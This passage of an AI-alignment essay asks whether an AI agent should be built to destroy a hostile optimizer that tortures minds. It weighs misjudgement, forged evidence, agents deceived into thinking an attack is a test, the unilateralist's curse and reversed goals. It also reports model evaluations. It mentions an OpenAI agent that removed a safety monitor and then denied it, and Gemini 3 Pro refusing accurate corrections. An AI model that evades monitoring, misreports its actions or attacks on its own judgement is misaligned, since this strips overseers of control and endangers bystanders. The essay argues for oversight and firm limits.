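In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) suggests that distant agents might also matter because there may be a "cosmic host", a being or set of beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It could consist of galactic civilisations, superintelligent AIs, the creators of a simulation we live in, or gods. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, mainly because it could exist in so many ways. Its members might share norms, either because advanced civilisations come to want similar things or because they cooperate, perhaps by predicting one another's choices without ever meeting.

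The agent might have selfish reasons to respect these norms, since it might meet the host one day or already be inside one of the host's simulations. Bostrom thinks there could be moral reasons too. The norms might be part of what morality is, the host might know far more about morality than we do, or a newcomer might owe its elders some deference. He compares the newcomer to a train passenger who leaves the window open because everyone else in the compartment wants it open, and to a visitor who follows the house rules.

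Bostrom writes that a "good cosmic citizen" would be modest, lawful and cooperative. If members of the host were fighting, it might offer humanitarian aid, encourage both sides to obey the laws of war, and propose settlements that left everyone better off. He warns that clumsy meddling by third parties can do harm, and that the host may not welcome a quarrelsome superintelligence. An agent known for destroying its neighbours would therefore have to justify its conduct to the host.

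In practice, nobody knows what the norms are. Bostrom lists several ways the host might count its members' wishes, such as one vote for each civilisation or one for each unit of energy, and says that we shouldn't insist on whichever seems fairest to us. But an agent that doesn't know who is voting or how the votes are counted can't tell what the host wants. The host might also be deeply divided, or might not exist.

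Even if the agent knew the host's norms, it might have no duty to obey them. Bostrom considers the possibility that most of the host's members are AIs whose makers failed to align them. Such a host could be indifferent to torture. Its power would give the agent a reason to fear it but not to respect it or treat it as an authority on morality. Bostrom's own examples of deference involve open windows, odd house rules and laws that are at most mildly harmful. They don't support deferring to a norm that protects torture, just as a guest who hears screaming from the cellar need not obey a house rule against going downstairs.

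The norms might, however, forbid the agent to tolerate extreme suffering. Bostrom's human examples of large-scale norms include the Geneva Conventions and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, both of which prohibit torture. Beings who had cooperated for a very long time might well have a similar rule, especially if many of them could suffer. A good cosmic citizen would then have to act against the hostile optimizer, and an agent that chose coexistence out of deference to the norms would be violating them.

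But human law also restricts who may cross a border by force, and for what purpose, so the same analogy suggests that the host might forbid a private war. An agent that has to guess could reasonably expect the host to view an attack more favorably if it followed a serious offer than if it came without warning. Otherwise, the agent has some reason to guess that the host would permit an attack and some reason to guess that it would forbid one, and it knows much more about the captives and its own people than about anyone who might be watching.

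## Should an AI be built to act on a preference for destruction?

A philosopher describing the agent's choice can stipulate that the captives exist, that they are in agony and that an attack would succeed. The engineers who build the agent can only give it a tendency to attack when it believes these things, and it will act on that tendency even when those beliefs are false. Someone could therefore think it right to destroy the optimizer in the case as described and still refuse to build an agent that would act this way.

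### Mistaking what suffers

Suppose that one in every 1,000 systems the agent meets runs minds in agony, and that the agent's test for this is 99 percent accurate for both harmful and harmless systems. Among 100,000 systems, 100 are harmful, and the agent correctly identifies 99 of them. It also misidentifies 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones as harmful. If it attacks every system it identifies as harmful, only about 9 percent of its targets are torturing anyone. The disposition to attack would be worth having only if a justified attack did, on average, more than ten times as much good as a mistaken one did harm.

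If the test wrongly flagged only one harmless system in 10,000, about 91 percent of the attacks would hit a torturer. But to confirm an error rate that low, the designers would need a large collection of systems that they already knew to be suffering or not suffering. Nobody can assemble one without a validated theory of consciousness.

The agent can also miss real victims, especially those that show no sign of suffering. Making the agent more willing to attack does not help these victims, and it puts more harmless systems in danger.

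### Being deceived into attacking

A rival that knows about the disposition and wants a third party destroyed could forge evidence of torture there to get the agent to attack. It could also try repeatedly. If the agent detects 95 percent of forgeries, 50 independent attempts have about a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Requiring evidence from several separate sources would help, unless the rival controlled them all.

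A deceiver might instead persuade the agent that the attack isn't real. Developers often test AI systems in simulated situations, so an agent might fire a real weapon believing it was in a test. OpenAI addressed a version of this problem in October 2026, when it revised its Model Spec, the public document describing how it wants its models to behave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a rule that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects. The gap would matter here because, if the agent erased the captives to end their pain, their deaths would be the intended effect, not a side effect.

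### Overrating its chances

An agent can be right about the captives' suffering and still misjudge whether a war would succeed. In the earlier figures, an agent that cared only about suffering preferred an attack to the settlement only if the attack had more than about an 89 percent chance of success. The ordinary process of choosing a plan tends to inflate the agent's estimate of that chance.

Suppose the agent compares 100 plans, each with a true 60 percent chance of success. Its estimates are off by up to 35 percentage points in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. On average, the plan that looks best will appear to have about a 94 percent chance. The agent would choose that plan over the settlement, and the expected suffering would be 8.6 units instead of 3.

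Considering more plans makes this bias worse, since the agent has more chances to find one that it badly overrates. The agent could correct for the bias by lowering its estimates, but it would have to know how large its errors usually are, and it will probably have fought few wars that it could learn this from.

### Acting alone

Suppose ten well-meaning AIs are watching the same optimizer, and an attack would be a mistake. Each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it should attack. If any one of them can attack alone, the chance of an attack is about 40 percent. If six of the ten must agree, the chance is about three in a million. Philosophers call the first situation the unilateralist's curse.

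The calculation assumes that the AIs make mistakes independently. Ten copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote among them would be little safer than letting one copy decide. The other judges would provide a real check only if they reasoned differently, as humans or AIs from other developers might.

Disagreement is also evidence. Suppose each of the ten AIs independently judges correctly 90 percent of the time, and the attack is initially as likely to be right as wrong. If one AI favours the attack and nine oppose it, the odds are about 43 million to one against it. But the captives have no vote, and the majority might well share a bias, for instance because they profit from the optimizer's work or don't believe that software can suffer. Any shared bias would make the odds much less extreme.

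An agent that always deferred to the majority would sometimes abandon people it should have helped. But if it dismissed everyone else as biased, outside observers couldn't tell it from an agent whose own judgement had failed.

### A goal with the wrong sign

All these errors leave the agent trying to reduce suffering. A worse possibility is a near miss, in which a small mistake in a goal about suffering makes the AI produce it. *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) proposes that developers keep an AI's design far from any design that would lead to a fate worse than death, meaning any outcome worse than an AI that quickly kills everyone and fills the universe with paperclips.

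The proposal's main example is an AI that contains an exact description, V, of everything humans value. An AI that maximises V and one that maximises −V differ only by a minus sign, so a single error could turn the best possible system into the worst.

An AI built to fight suffering has a similar weakness. It needs weapons, and it needs a detailed model of suffering to find the captives and judge how badly off they are. If its goal were reversed, it would already have much of what it needs to cause extreme suffering.

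One precaution is to build an AI for a limited task, without a detailed model of suffering. If such an AI went wrong, it would be more likely to make something pointless, such as paperclips, than to torture. But an AI with no concept of suffering cannot try to avoid causing it. Suppose that concern for suffering would cut the suffering an AI causes as a by-product from 5 units to 1, but would produce 10,000 units if it were reversed. Including the concern then reduces expected suffering only if the chance of a reversal is below about one in 2,500.

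The other way is to add a decoy, much like the surrogate goals that protect an agent from threats. The AI's goal becomes V + W, where W strongly penalizes something harmless and useless, such as platinum spheres. Suppose the same matter could hold either tortured minds, which count as −100 in V, or spheres, which count as −1,000 in W. A working AI makes neither. If an error reverses the whole goal, the AI would gain 100 from the minds or 1,000 from the spheres, so it fills space with spheres.

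This fails if the error reverses only V, because the AI would still avoid spheres but start making tortured minds. That could easily happen if the AI learned V from human ratings in one part of the system and its designers wrote W by hand in another. A decoy also doesn't protect against subtler mistakes, such as a wrong idea of what happiness is.

Testing would probably reveal a complete reversal before deployment. But a faulty update or damaged memory could cause one afterward, and it might go unnoticed until the AI had acted on it. An AI with standing permission to attack could do a great deal of harm before anyone noticed.

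### What language models choose in 30 scenarios

Developers shape a modern AI's dispositions indirectly, through training, and then have to find out what the system does. In March 2026, the project *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* tested how language models choose between priorities like the ones discussed here.

Language models generated the scenarios from science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myth. In each one, the tested model had to choose between human welfare, the reduction of suffering, and the norms of Bostrom's cosmic host. The scenarios also had a fourth answer, which favoured following a proper procedure, but the evaluations did not use it, so the models couldn't pick the option that a cautious agent might have wanted. Most models went through the scenarios three times, and some only once.

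With no further instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 chose human welfare 53 percent of the time, reducing suffering 40 percent and cosmic norms 7 percent. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, chose human welfare about 20 percentage points more often. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 mostly chose to reduce suffering. Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose cosmic norms 18 percent of the time, more often than the Claude or GPT models.

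These percentages come from very few answers. If each scenario counts as one independent observation, the margin of error on the 53 percent is about 18 points either way, so the test doesn't show that Opus 4.6 cares more about human welfare than about suffering, even in fiction.

The project also gave the models a constitution, a document of principles to follow while answering. To write it, six simulated delegates with different moral outlooks amended a list of 37 clauses, in a version of the moral parliament. One version of the document treated the existence of a cosmic host as 90 percent likely. It changed the answers of three Claude models as follows, in percentage points:

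| Model | Human welfare | Reducing suffering | Cosmic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | −18 | +15 | +4 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | −14 | +5 | +10 |
| Opus 4.6 | −3 | 0 | +3 |

Three models from one company each responded differently to the same text, though with so few runs, some of the difference may be due to chance. A developer who put a principle about destruction into such a document couldn't assume that every model would respond to it in the same way.

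One scenario, "Empathy Engine", resembles the agent's problem. Trillions of simulated beings suffer intensely, and the answer that follows cosmic norms is to keep the engine running. Without a constitution, models tended to choose that answer. With the constitution that favoured the cosmic host, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Qwen 3 all switched to reducing suffering.

The likely reason is that the constitution also gave the prevention of severe suffering absolute priority, much as a lexical threshold view does. This kind of priority appeared in three of the four models' explanations. Qwen's explanation was instead that if similar agents everywhere tolerated such suffering, they would destroy the basis for cooperation between them. A version of Qwen that did not reason before answering kept the engine running. This is one scenario with a handful of runs, but it suggests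 that a single clause about extreme suffering can override a constitution's main purpose. A developer should be very careful with such a clause in the constitution of an AI that has weapons.

A model can also misread its principles and confidently reject accurate corrections from its peers. In one small example, a panel discussion between three models, Gemini 3 Pro argued as though the probability of a cosmic host were 90 percent, although its constitution put it at roughly ten percent. The other two models corrected it with quotations. In one of two runs, it never conceded and accused them of inventing a more comfortable document. The behaviour had stopped by late March and may have been a quirk of a model that Google was retiring.

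Developers have since replaced all these models, and OpenAI had moved on to its GPT-6 series by October 2026. Even for the models tested, the answers are weak evidence of how they would act. Choosing an answer in a story has no consequences, and stopping an engine is very different from starting a war that could kill a trillion bystanders. An AI's account of its own actions may also be unreliable. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

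### What developers ask of their models

The October 2026 Model Spec has five central values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. These values can conflict, and OpenAI wants its models to use judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. But OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* adds that they should do so "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". Minimising harm includes respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

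The revision added a principle on oversight at the document's highest level, which no instruction in a conversation can override. The fullest account is in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report. The model must remain "corrigible", meaning it lets authorised people correct it or shut it down. It must accept that its judgement can be wrong even when it feels certain, and that its judgement doesn't override the legitimate decisions of those responsible for governing it. It may not hide relevant information or evade monitoring. If it disagrees with a decision, it should object through proper channels where they exist.

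Mowshowitz points out another new rule, that the model should not get around a prohibition through delegation or indirect action. An AI that followed it couldn't persuade a less restricted system to launch the attack.

If the aligned agent followed the Spec, it would report what it had found in the optimizer's domain and could argue for a rescue, but it wouldn't attack on its own judgement. It might have to refuse an order to attack, because the Spec's red lines forbid using OpenAI's models for violence or to develop weapons of mass destruction, among other things. It is unclear whether switching off an unconscious machine would count as violence.

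In March 2026, OpenAI said that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If it trained models to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone who used them. That is a good reason for restraint in a company with a vast number of users. It is a weaker reason in the agent's case, where the torture is wrong under most moral views and the dispute is over what the agent may do about it.

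Anthropic took a different approach in the constitution it wrote for Claude. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and says Claude's constitution emphasizes character and virtue. A rule can forbid a particular act in advance, and outsiders can test whether a model obeys it. Good character is supposed to guide a model through situations nobody thought to write a rule for, but it is harder to check. The hostile optimizer is such a situation, and an undetected flaw in the agent's character could kill a trillion people.

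A published document only states what the developer wants, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about hard cases. A model could learn to obey a limit in every easy example and still find reasons to break it when the stakes seemed high enough.

### Firm limits and the extreme case

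The agent could be given a firm rule against launching any attack that could kill on a large scale unless the people it serves have authorised it, regardless of its own calculations. This rule covers every error described above because the agent doesn't need to know which error it is making. Harmless neighbours would also have less reason to arm themselves. And testers can check whether an agent obeys a rule much more easily than whether it has weighed a trillion lives correctly.

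A limit also protects the agent from persuasive arguments. If an agent finds a seemingly sound case for killing a trillion people, the case may be correct, but the agent has more likely made a mistake or been misled. Without a limit, the agent's safety depends on how well it can spot bad arguments.

The objection is that a limit could forbid the right act when it matters most. Suppose that letting the agent decide for itself would lead to mistaken wars that killed a trillion people on average, but would also give it a one-in-a-billion chance of saving Vinding's 10²⁴ victims. That chance would save 10¹⁵ people in expectation, a thousand times as many as the mistakes would kill, so on these figures the limit would do far more harm than good.

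But the same kind of calculation can also be a reason not to give the agent this freedom. If the freedom also added a one-in-a-billion chance that an agent with a reversed goal would torture as many people, the expected benefit would disappear. The ordinary errors are far easier to estimate than either probability, and they are a reason to keep the limit.

The objection is harder to answer if the people who could authorise an attack are all dead, or if the ruler who controls the agent has allied with the optimizer. An agent that strictly obeyed the limit would then leave the captives in agony for ever. The Model Spec gives precedence only to legitimate decisions, which might free the agent to act, but the agent would have to judge legitimacy itself and could get that wrong as easily as anything else. An agent with a corrupted goal would have every reason to conclude that its overseers had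 lost their authority. Any rule that let a correct agent act on its own judgement would also let a mistaken agent act if it were equally confident.

Designers can reduce the harm a limit causes without removing it. They could let the agent take reversible actions alone, such as pausing programs or blocking the optimizer's expansion, and require authorisation for anything that destroys minds. Waiting for authorisation prolongs the captives' suffering, but often by a small fraction. If they would otherwise suffer for a thousand years, a one-year review would leave a thousandth of that suffering in place. That is worth accepting for a real chance of discovering that the evidence was forged. Delay is much more dangerous if the optimizer will soon be too strong to attack, but a forger would also claim this to prevent a review.

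The limit will therefore sometimes be wrong, and a developer who adopts it has to accept that the agent may abandon captives it could have saved. This is easier to accept if people can revise the limit as tests for suffering improve and the agent builds up a record of sound judgement. A developer can give a restrained agent more freedom later, but if the agent is free to attack from the start, its first serious mistake may leave nobody to correct it.
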